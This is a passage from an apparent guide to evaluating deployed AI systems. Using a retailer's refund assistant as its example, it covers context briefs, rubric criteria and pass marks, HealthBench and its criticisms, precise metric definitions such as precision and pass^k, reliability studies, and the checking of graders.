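A buyer can avoid much of the problem by limiting the system instead of the model. The retailer has given the refund assistant one task, so the retailer can write an intended-use statement for it, even though the vendor could not write one for the underlying model. Customers can still type anything into the chat window, so the retailer has to define what the assistant does with messages outside that task, as a car's designers have to define what happens at the edge of its domain.

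### Who decides what matters

Holmes and colleagues recommend involving the people who decide whether to deploy a system, those who will use the findings or be accountable for them, and those who stand to gain or lose from how an evaluator sets the criteria. They offer no rule for settling disagreements among these groups and acknowledge that office politics can limit what people will say or record.

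Their rail example has a gap of this kind. It lists job candidates as stakeholders, but the interviews cover only HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and the sample brief omits candidates from its line on stakeholders. An applicant might have asked whether rejected candidates can find out why the system ranked them low, but the table of concerns omits this question.

Laws can leave people out in the same way. A discussion published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes New York City's Local Law 144, the country's first law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits check for differences by race, ethnicity or sex, and advocates questioned why the law did not require more. An auditor could follow the law and miss a tool that ranks older applicants lower, because legislators did not include age in what the audits must measure.

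At the retailer, managers worry about fraud, employees about the number of escalated cases, and customers about getting their money back. Letting anyone harmed by an error add a construct to the brief would be fairer than a vote among the people in the room, which would favour the retailer because the customers aren't there. The manager accountable for the assistant would then set the pass marks and record the reasons. If customers can't take part, the team can interview a few whose requests the retailer refused, or read old complaints.

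The retailer still makes the final decision under this arrangement, but the trade-offs are visible. If the brief lists false fraud flags as a separate construct, a manager who accepts more of them to stop more fraud has to do so openly. That may be enough for refunds, but it would be harder to defend for software that decides who receives a public benefit, because a person it wrongly refuses can't go to another provider.

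### How much detail is enough

A common-sense objection is that describing the setting takes too much time and effort. A workplace has endless details, interviews take employees away from their work, and the returns policy may change before the brief is finished. Holmes and colleagues concede that many organisations lack the necessary skills and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date. A small retailer might prefer to switch the assistant on for a week and fix whatever breaks.

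A trial like that would reveal problems that no interviewer had thought of. But the retailer would need to know what counts as a problem, and customers who gave up after a wrong refusal would leave no complaint. The objection is right about a complete description, but nobody needs one. A detail belongs in the brief if changing it would change the test items, the criteria or the decision to accept the system. The brief would therefore say that customers write on their phones, because this affects what their messages look like, but it could probably leave out the colour of the chat window.

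The effort should also depend on how much harm errors can do. For refunds, an afternoon with two experienced employees and a stack of disputed cases may be enough, while a hospital would need much more. Holmes and colleagues give no figures for the cost of their method or the number of failures it prevents, so the best argument for a short brief is that it takes little time to write.

The retailer's brief for the refund assistant has six lines:

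| Item | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Users | Customers of the online shop, many of them writing on a phone, and the employees who take over escalated cases |
| Decision | Grant, refuse or escalate one refund request under the current returns policy, explain the decision, and flag suspected fraud |
| Inputs | The customer's messages and photographs, the order record and the policy, but no contact with the courier and no view of the returned item |
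| Time and review | The customer waits in the chat; nobody reviews a grant or refusal before it takes effect; an employee decides every escalated case |
| What happens to the output | The shop pays granted refunds at once; a customer can ask an employee to reconsider a refusal; fraud flags go to an employee and the customer doesn't see them |
| Excluded uses | Purchases in physical shops, injury claims and legal disputes, all of which the assistant must pass to an employee without deciding them |

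## Turning "appropriate" into criteria and pass marks

The retailer's brief describes the refund assistant's work, but the evaluator needs criteria for judging each output, and the retailer has to decide how many failures to accept.

### What a criterion needs

A criterion should cover one property that the grader can observe. "The assistant decides correctly and explains the decision politely" covers two, so it is unclear how a grader should mark a correct decision in a rude message. A grader can see whether the assistant refunded €40, but not whether it "understood" the customer.

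Vague criteria leave too much to the grader's judgment. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives "does not overstate certainty" and "appropriately recommends urgent care" as examples. Under the first, one grader might object to the word "probably" and another only to "definitely". A criterion like "The answer tells the user to call an ambulance" is easier to apply, but it suits only some conversations, so evaluators often have to write criteria case by case.

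The criterion should also name the document or record that establishes what is right. For the refund assistant, this could be the returns policy in force on the day of the request. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every criterion that makes a medical claim to a record of the source's title, year, version and exact passage. It ranks current guidelines and regulators' safety documents highest, followed by professional consensus statements and then textbooks. If a guideline changes, a team with such records can find the criteria that depend on it.

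Borderline examples show graders what separates a pass from a fail. If the policy allows returns within 30 days, requests on day 12 and day 90 are easy to judge. A parcel that the customer posts on day 30 and the shop receives on day 33 is harder, so the evaluator should decide that case before grading starts and record the decision with the criterion.

Each criterion also needs a severity, which describes the harm a failure would do. Three levels are enough for refunds. A minor failure wastes a little of a person's time, a moderate one deprives a person of money or a refund until someone corrects it, and a serious one does harm that is hard to reverse.

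### Errors in both directions

The criteria have to cover both releasing too much and withholding too much, as the guardrail rules in NIST's ARIA programme do. If they cover only one of these errors, a system can pass by constantly making the other. For example, an assistant that refuses every request would pass a test that checks only for payments to fraudsters, even though it turns away every honest customer.

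*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes over-triage and under-triage in a list of 13 kinds of medical error. Over-triage means sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, for example for a tension headache after a bad night's sleep. An example of under-triage is telling someone with chest pain to wait a few hours. Most of the clinicians who reviewed examples thought over-triage was unlikely to harm the patient. That justifies giving it a lower severity, but the criterion is still necessary because a system that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would be useless to patients and would fill the waiting rooms.

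Whether false positives or false negatives matter more depends on the system's purpose. The GovAI Coalition's *Guide to Measuring AI Performance* (2024), written for public agencies that buy AI, describes a system that counts hikers in the woods. For safety, mistaking a deer for a hiker matters much less than missing a hiker. A gunshot detector has to avoid both errors, since it is ineffective if it misses gunshots or reacts to fireworks.

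### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how models respond in conversations about health. It scores each response with a rubric, a set of criteria with rules for combining them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Some are synthetic, and others come from people who were trying to make models fail.

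Physicians wrote criteria for the individual conversations. OpenAI explains in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that its physicians review example responses, describe ideal behaviour and identify failures, and that this feedback becomes criteria. For *HealthBench Professional*, a newer benchmark based on clinicians' own tasks, three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases.

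Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, but never zero. Positive points reward desirable content, while negative points penalise errors and safety risks. A grading model decides whether the response meets each criterion. The response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum possible positive points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the last step as averaging the scores over all conversations with equal weight and limiting the result to between 0 and 1.

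Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 9, 8 and 3 points and one criterion worth −8 for dangerous advice. A response that meets all three positive criteria but contains dangerous advice scores (20 − 8) / 20 = 0.6. A harmless response that omits only the 8-point item scores 12 / 20, which is also 0.6. An evaluator who cares about the difference between an omission and dangerous advice therefore has to count serious errors separately.

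Leading models still score well below the maximum. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 on *HealthBench Professional* when it ran in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, so these scores don't mean that about half of ordinary answers are bad.

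In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in November on 79 HealthBench conversations they had adapted for Japan. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.63, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.61 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.57. The top commercial models still incurred 34 to 42 of the heaviest penalties (8 to 10 points).

### The same answer in two countries

Hisada and colleagues also measured how much the setting affects a score. They graded the same responses with two sets of criteria, one that a model had only translated into Japanese and one that physicians had checked and adapted to Japanese health care.

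In one conversation, a user reported acute chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not driving. The response scored 0.51 on the translated criteria, which came from a Brazilian case, required a Brazilian emergency number and penalised any response that didn't suggest taking aspirin. It scored 0.84 on the adapted criteria. None of the 54 responses from 18 models met the translated version of the 9-point criterion about calling an ambulance, but 48 met the adapted version.

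The averages hid this problem. Adaptation raised the overall mean score by only 0.027 and left the ranking of models much the same. But where both versions had the same conversation, the grader changed its mark on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when it regraded unchanged criteria. The translated test would therefore have been nearly as good for a buyer who only wanted to rank models, but it would often have misled a Japanese clinic checking whether the advice was right for its patients.

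### Objections to HealthBench

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, objects that the points HealthBench assigns to each criterion have no transparent rationale or formal link to medical evidence. Hisada and colleagues also found plain mistakes in the rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and one rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics.

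Farrow and colleagues raise the more serious objection that rubrics miss errors their writers didn't anticipate. They had one model plant a medical error in each of another model's responses, then scored both versions. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in about 80% of the reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the two versions most often tied. If a tie counts as half a win, the original responses won about 60% of the comparisons on HealthBench, compared with the 50% expected from a rubric that couldn't detect the errors at all. In one example, a hundredfold overdose made no visible difference to the score.

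Rubrics detected more of the errors when a criterion named the specific fact that the error had changed. Farrow and colleagues also added a criterion for each kind of error. These criteria caught about 91% of the fabricated evidence in a subset of HealthBench, but the grader often flagged real studies as fabricated.

No evaluator can list every possible error in advance, so a high rubric score doesn't rule out serious errors. A sensible precaution is to have an expert read a sample of outputs without the rubric and report anything harmful. The evaluator can then add criteria for the errors the expert finds.

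### Rubrics for long tasks

The UK AI Security Institute scores much longer outputs, such as laboratory plans of more than 3,000 tokens (word fragments). *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) illustrates the method with a plan for genetically modifying a petunia to resist a pesticide. Experts write requirements for scores from 0 to 10, and each score includes all the requirements of the lower ones. The grader works upwards and stops at the first requirement that the plan fails. A plan counts as feasible if it scores 5 or more. Below that, it lacks something essential and wouldn't work without corrections.

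This method can give two very different plans the same score. If both miss the same early step, both might get 2, even if one is otherwise excellent. The institute therefore also lists all the requirements, assigns each 1 to 4 points based on its importance and difficulty, and reports the percentage of points earned. This partial credit shows how close a model is to succeeding, but only the 0-to-10 score indicates whether the plan would work.

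Experts checked a small sample of the plans that the grading model had rated feasible and downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the grading model had accepted a generic vector, the DNA that carries the new gene, when the rubric required the plan to name a specific one. Pencharz and colleagues advise asking the experts whether such a requirement is necessary. The evaluator should delete it if it isn't; otherwise, the rubric should state that a generic vector is wrong.

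They also recommend listing every valid approach, because the grader will give a low score to a good plan that the rubric leaves out. This takes experts a lot of time, and little of the work can be reused for the next task. Some problems appear only when newer models write more detailed answers, so even a tested rubric needs revision.

### Where a pass mark comes from

The right pass mark depends on the consequences of mistakes, so generic ranges, such as the 85% to 100% the GovAI Coalition lists for accuracy, are only a rough guide. An evaluator can justify a more specific number in four ways.

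A pass mark can come from a law or policy. San José, for example, requires public communications to be written at or below an eighth-grade reading level, or a third-grade level in emergencies. A limit like this is easy to defend because the evaluator didn't choose it. But legislators and managers tend to limit what they can easily measure, and an evacuation notice can meet the reading-level limit and still name the wrong road.

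**A pass mark can be based on the performance of current practice**, as in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 criteria, so the researchers set the threshold at 10. A pass mark set this way accepts whatever is wrong with current practice. Here it requires only a third of the criteria that the benchmark's own physicians thought worth including, and an answer could reach it with ten unimportant ones because all the criteria count equally. Zheng and colleagues caution that 10 is not a universal threshold for clinical safety.

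A company can set a pass mark by comparing the expected cost of errors with the cost of checking for them. Suppose an employee's check of a refund costs €4 and catches every payment to a wrong account, and each such payment costs €400 to put right. If the assistant makes this error in a share *p* of cases, working without checks costs an average of 400 × *p* euros per case, so skipping the check saves money only if *p* is below 1%. This calculation makes the reasons for a pass mark explicit, but it depends on estimates. If the error cost only €200, the limit would be 2%. A company may also count only its own costs and ignore the customer who waits two weeks for the money.

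Educational testing has established methods for turning expert judgement into a pass mark. In the contrasting-groups method, experts sort whole pieces of work into acceptable and unacceptable without seeing the scores, and the evaluator sets the pass mark at the score that best separates the two groups. The result depends on which experts take part. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that a small group set their threshold for a feasible plan, and would prefer the consensus of a larger group. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that medical AI relies too heavily on opinions and guidelines instead of data on patient outcomes. If expert opinion defines the right answer, a system will be marked wrong when it is right and the experts are mistaken.

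These methods of setting a pass mark work best together. Legal limits have to come first, since a company can't trade them against savings. The cost of errors is a good basis for the mark when failures are rare and expensive, and current practice is a reasonable minimum for everything else if someone has checked how good it is. Experts can then review outputs just above and below the proposed mark to judge whether it is sensible.

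### When experts disagree about the right output

Qualified people often disagree about whether an output is acceptable. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether responses met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their marks, so replacing the strictest or most lenient ones would have changed little.

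Missing information made disagreement much more likely. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medical question itself had no settled answer, almost the same as in the clear cases. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better test items would remove only some of the disagreement.

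The evaluator should therefore begin by asking the experts what they assumed. If they made different assumptions about a fact missing from the test item, the evaluator can add that fact. But if real users would leave it out too, adding it makes the test easier than the real task, and the right output may be a question to the user. If the experts interpreted the criterion differently, it needs clearer wording.

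Experts sometimes disagree even when they have the same facts and read the criterion the same way. A current guideline or policy may settle the matter. If both outputs are defensible, the criterion can accept either. Otherwise the person accountable for the system has to choose and record the reason. The worst solution is to leave both opinions in the rubric, as in the HealthBench item that both rewarded and penalised stopping a medication.

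A majority vote is often impossible, since 94% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas studied had only two physicians. Even with more, a vote can hide a good objection. If one expert out of five considers an output dangerous, the others should hear why before they accept it. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every expert's mark, so that a reader can tell a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority. The evaluator can then report contested cases separately instead of dropping them, which would leave only the easier cases in the test.

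### The refund assistant's criteria and pass marks

The retailer writes three criteria for the assistant's decisions. The explanation and the fraud flag need their own.

| Criterion | Evidence | Borderline example | Severity of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision follows the returns policy | The policy in force on the day of the request and the order record | A parcel posted on day 30 and delivered on day 33 is on time | Moderate |
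| The amount is correct | The order record and the policy's rules on postage | If the customer paid partly with a discount code, the refund covers only what they paid | Moderate |
| Unclear cases go to an employee | The policy, the order record and the brief's list of excluded uses | The customer describes the shoes as unworn, but the photograph shows marks on the soles | Moderate, or serious for an injury claim |

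A case is unclear if essential information is missing, the records conflict or the policy doesn't settle it. If two experienced employees with the full record can't agree on a case, the assistant should escalate it. The policy also requires the assistant to decide clear cases itself, so it can't pass by sending everything to employees. When the right decision is a refusal or an escalation, the correct amount is zero.

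The three criteria don't cover every serious error. For example, the assistant could approve the right refund for the right amount but pay it into a stranger's account. Graders therefore also check every case for serious errors, including any that nobody listed beforehand. A case is acceptable if it meets all three criteria and contains no serious error.

The retailer sets two pass marks, and the assistant has to reach both:

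- At least 90% of cases are acceptable.
- Under 1% of cases contain a serious error, such as paying the wrong account.

The 90% mark could come from current practice, if a supervisor rechecked a sample of employees' past decisions and found about nine in ten acceptable. This mark allows for mistakes that an employee can correct when a customer objects. The 1% comes from the cost calculation. With only the 90% mark, an assistant could pay the wrong account in 5% of cases and still pass.

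## Writing a metric precisely

The retailer requires at least 90% of cases to be acceptable but doesn't specify how to count timeouts or retries, so two teams could run the same test and get different percentages. Suppose the refund assistant answers 870 of 1,000 test requests acceptably and 80 unacceptably, and runs out of time on the other 50. If the evaluator leaves out the timeouts, the score is 870 / 950 = 91.6% and the assistant passes. If timeouts count as failures, the score is 87% and it fails. If the test software automatically retries the 50 requests and 40 of them succeed, the score is 91% and it passes.

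### The parts of a definition

A complete definition settles these choices before the test. For the refund assistant, it could look like this:

| Part | The refund assistant's main metric |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | One refund request, from the customer's first message to the assistant's decision |
| Population | All requests that customers send through the chat window, including excluded uses such as injury claims |
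| Sampling | A random draw from recent requests |
| Numerator | Requests that meet all three criteria and contain no serious error |
| Denominator | All sampled requests |
| Missing or invalid output | Timeouts, unreadable outputs and refusals to answer count as failures |
| Attempts | One per request, with no retries that a customer wouldn't get |
| Aggregation | Every request counts equally, with separate results for each language and type of request |

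Refusing to answer is different from refusing a refund, which may be the right decision. Timeouts count as failures here because they leave the customer without a decision. If the evaluator's own network went down, it would be fairer to repeat the affected requests and report how many there were.

The time limit matters too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They allowed five minutes for each customer-service task and up to three retries after a temporary connection failure. A retailer whose customers leave the chat after one minute would need a shorter limit.

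The same system can score differently on a different population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent's average is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80% = 35%. With equal shares, it would be 50%. Running each task more often would make either figure more precise, but it wouldn't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the mix of difficulties can change both the ranking of agents and the decision to deploy one.

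If graders give partial marks, the definition also needs a threshold for success. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses 0.75 and tests how other thresholds change the agents' ranking. At 0.70 and 0.80, the correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.89, where 1 means an identical order, but at 0.90 it fell to 0.74. A buyer comparing two closely ranked agents would therefore want to know the threshold.

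### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

The fraud flag sorts requests into two classes, so the evaluator can use the standard classification measures, which ISO/IEC TS 4213 also covers:

- Sensitivity = flagged fraudulent requests / all fraudulent requests
- Specificity = unflagged honest requests / all honest requests
- Precision = flagged fraudulent requests / all flagged requests

Sensitivity is also called recall. Precision here means the probability that a flagged request is fraudulent. In metrology, the same term means agreement between repeated measurements.

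Suppose the flag has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Its precision depends on how common fraud is, as two sets of 10,000 requests show:

| | Half of requests are fraudulent | 1% of requests are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests | 5,000 | 100 |
| Fraudulent requests flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Honest requests | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Honest requests flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 4,500 / 4,750 = 94.7% | 90 / 585 = 15.4% |

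The flag distinguishes fraudulent customers from honest ones equally well in both columns. But when fraud is rare, even a small error rate among the many honest customers produces more false alarms than there are frauds. An employee who expected 94.7% precision would treat nearly every flagged customer as a fraudster and would be wrong about more than five out of six of them.

Evaluators have a good reason to include extra fraud in a test set, since a random sample of 500 requests would contain only about five cases. They can still estimate precision in use by combining the measured sensitivity and specificity with the real share of fraud, *f*:

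precision = (sensitivity × *f*) / (sensitivity × *f* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *f*))

This assumes that the two rates are the same in real use as in the test. They may differ if, for example, the test frauds are cruder than real ones.

Accuracy, the share of requests that the flag classifies correctly, is a poor metric for rare events. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, this flag is about 95% accurate, while a flag that never went off would be 99% accurate and catch no fraud.

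### Weighting errors by cost

Developers can usually adjust how readily a system flags requests, trading missed fraud against false alarms. If the retailer knows what each error costs, it can choose the setting with the lowest total cost. Suppose every flagged request costs €4 to check and every missed fraud costs €100. In 10,000 requests with 100 frauds, the current flag misses 10 frauds and flags 585 requests, which costs 10 × €100 + 585 × €4 = €3,340. A version with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity misses twice as many frauds (20) but flags only 179 requests, which lowers the total cost to €2,716.

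If each missed fraud cost €300 instead, the current flag would be cheaper, at €5,340 against €6,716. The two versions cost the same at about €162 per missed fraud. Calculating this break-even point helps because the retailer then needs to know only whether a typical fraud costs more or less than €162.

Cost weighting works well when errors are frequent, the same organisation pays for all of them and someone can estimate the amounts. The calculation above leaves out what honest customers lose by waiting. Weighting is even less suitable for irreversible errors, because a system could offset one by saving money elsewhere. The retailer's separate 1% limit on serious errors prevents this.

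### Success over repeated attempts

Language models are partly random, so the assistant may grant a refund on one attempt and refuse it on the next. An average success rate doesn't show how often this happens, so evaluators also report the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts (pass@k) and the chance that all *k* attempts succeed (pass^k).

Two assistants can both average a 90% success rate when one always succeeds on the same 90% of cases and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on any given case, independently each time.

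| | Always the same 90% of cases | Every case with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 90% | 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999% |
| Success in all five attempts | 90% | 0.9⁵ = 59% |

The retailer would probably prefer the first assistant. Once it knew which kinds of request fail, it could send those to employees. The second assistant might fail on any request, so the retailer would have to check everything. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument for testing each task several times.

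At-least-once success suits work where someone can recognise a good result and discard the others, such as writing a program that must pass automatic checks. All-attempt success is more relevant for refunds, because the shop pays immediately and can't choose the best of five decisions.

In practice, an evaluator runs each case *m* times and counts the successes, *c*. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the usual estimates for one case, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*:

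- pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)
- pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The evaluator then averages over the cases. Raising the overall average of 90% to the fifth power instead would give 59% for both assistants, which is wrong for the first.

The definition should also state how the metric is estimated. For an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates the chance of eight successes in a row as C(8, 8) / C(10, 8) = 1 / 45, or 2.2%. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8%. The first method is right on average over many tests and the second tends to be too high, but ten attempts are too few to estimate this chance reliably.

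Mistakes about the unit are worse. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives an invented example in which an evaluator treats the checks on one program as separate attempts to write it. One agent's program passes 4 of 10 checks and another's passes 2 of 5, so both pass 40% and neither fully works. The faulty calculation gives them pass@5 scores of 0.976 and 1.0, which makes both failed programs look nearly perfect and the one with fewer checks look better.

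The gap between occasional and consistent success is large in real tests. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores were two to three times as high when one success in three attempts was enough as when all three attempts had to succeed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, 20 times each. An attempt succeeded only if it left the company's records in the right state, with no missing or extra changes.

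| Model | Average success | At least once in 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | not compared here | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

The models are 15 points apart on average success but 37 points apart on completing a task every time. Claude Opus 5 resembles the first of the two invented assistants more than its average suggests. If it had a 66.5% chance of succeeding on each task, it would have completed only about 0.03% of tasks all 20 times.

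### The Princeton reliability study

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is dependable. From this they derived four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
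| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Technical faults, changed data formats, rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

**Outcome consistency** is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric means little without the success rate.

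The number of runs per task affects this score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.5 with two runs per task, because the two results would agree half the time, but 0.2 with five. Two teams could therefore apply the same formula to the same agent and get different scores because one ran each task more times.

**Prompt robustness** is accuracy on rephrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The **Brier score** is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When an agent is 90% confident, (*c* − *y*)² is 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

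Even these formulas contained a mistake at first. In March 2026, Princeton University's web page on the metrics, *Methodology*, gave a formula for outcome consistency that divided the variance of the results by the wrong quantity. With five runs per task, every task with mixed results scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times. Readers noticed a mistake in the calculation, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it for the final paper.

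The two documents also differ on discrimination, which measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The web page gives half a point when confidence is equal, but the paper's formula gives none. An agent that always reported 70% confidence would score 0.5 under the web page's rule and 0 under the paper's.

### What the study found

The version of the study that Princeton University described to NIST in March 2026 covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The final paper covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues gave them 165 general tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, changed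 data formats, simulated technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on tasks they had already solved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled technical faults well, but some did worse when an instruction was reworded.

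Newer models became better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they did not become noticeably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. The refund assistant can escalate the right cases only if it can identify the ones it is likely to get wrong.

The comparison between the benchmarks has changed since the first version. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general tasks and one-seventh as fast in customer service. In the final paper, customer service shows the larger gains. By then the researchers had corrected the consistency formula and added newer models, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the formula. The broader finding that reliability lags behind accuracy held in both versions, but it comes from only two benchmarks.

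The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Later models are still inconsistent, as the results for Claude Opus 5 show, and how inconsistent they are depends on the type of case. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on analytical tasks that required choosing between routes, with three attempts at each. On the tasks that required stopping, GPT-6 Astra got all three attempts right whenever it got any right. But on the tasks that called for a diversion, 11 of the 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and the best did so on 11.1% of them.

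Rabanser and colleagues argue that current agents need separate metrics for reliability because being capable doesn't guarantee being reliable. At 90% accuracy, an agent can still have either of the two patterns of failure described above. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails wouldn't need these metrics. They also acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable. For example, a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, even though it would score well on consistency.

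### What averages hide

A weighted average can hide severe errors, as HealthBench's points can, so the evaluator has to count those errors separately. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Suppose one assistant commits a low-severity violation in 10% of cases and another commits a high-severity one in 2.5%. Both score 1 − 0.025 = 0.975, even though the second assistant's violations may include paying strangers and the first's may be only skipped formalities.

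The weights are also open to dispute. The instructions for the study's grading model label scores from 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the researchers give those scores only the medium weight. Rabanser and colleagues do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for rare disasters. In their customer-service tests, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

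An overall score can hide weak results for a small group in the same way. Suppose 900 of the refund assistant's 1,000 test requests are in English and 100 are in other languages. If it handles 837 of the English requests acceptably (93%) and 65 of the others (65%), its overall score is 90.2% and it passes. Averaging the two groups equally would give 79%. The overall score weights every request equally, while the average weights the two language groups equally, so the definition has to specify which one determines whether the assistant passes. Each group's score is still needed alongside either figure.

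Li and colleagues found a much larger difference between types of work. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32.1% over all their tasks but scored 68.6% in retail and 8.3% in car insurance, so the average would mislead both a retailer and an insurer.

The retailer should compare the fraud flag's error rates across groups, as well as its success rates. *Statement 12* suggests demographic parity, which compares how often different groups receive the same outcome, such as a flag. But groups may differ in how often they commit fraud, so it is also worth comparing specificity, the share of honest customers who are not flagged. An overall specificity of 95% could mean 96% for nine tenths of honest customers and 86% for the rest. Honest customers in the smaller group would then be 3.5 times as likely to be flagged as those in the larger group.

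The context brief is a good source of groups to check. A random sample may contain too few people from a small group to give a useful result. The evaluator can sample more people from that group and then weight each group by its real share when calculating the overall score.

### The risk of selective reporting

A company that uses more metrics has more chances to find a flattering one. If a new version of a system were no better than the old one, and each of twelve independent metrics had a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance of at least one apparent improvement would be 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. Real metrics overlap, so this chance would usually be lower, but a company could raise it by also choosing among groups, thresholds and numbers of attempts.

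Combining everything into one score doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to choose the weights. Rabanser and colleagues let users reweight or exclude dimensions that don't suit their purpose. This is reasonable for a brainstorming tool, but a company that chooses after seeing its results could drop the dimensions on which it scored badly.

The best protection is to define the metrics before the test and report all of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs and keeping the metrics separate. The retailer could write down its two pass marks, the definition of each metric and the groups it will report, then give a dated copy to someone outside the project. It could still explore the data afterwards if it labelled those results exploratory.

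A company that fixes its metrics in advance can still choose easy ones, so the people who depend on the result should see the list before testing starts. If the team later finds a mistake in a formula, it can correct the formula but should publish the results under both the old and the corrected definitions, so that readers can see whether the correction changed the decision.

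## Checking the graders

The refund assistant's metric counts the outputs that a grader marks as acceptable. If the grader overlooks wrong refusals, the score will be too high, even if the metric is precisely defined. The retailer therefore has to choose its graders carefully and measure how often they are wrong.

### People, programs and models

| Grader | Good at detecting | Typical errors | Cost |
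|---|---|---|---|
| People | Unclear explanations, and problems that nobody listed | They disagree with each other | Minutes to hours of skilled work per output |
| Automated tests | Exact facts, such as the amount paid and the account | They reject valid alternatives and pass errors they don't check for | Work to write them, then almost nothing per output |
| AI models | Whether a text meets a criterion written in words | They miss errors and favour certain styles or authors | Usually cents or less per output |

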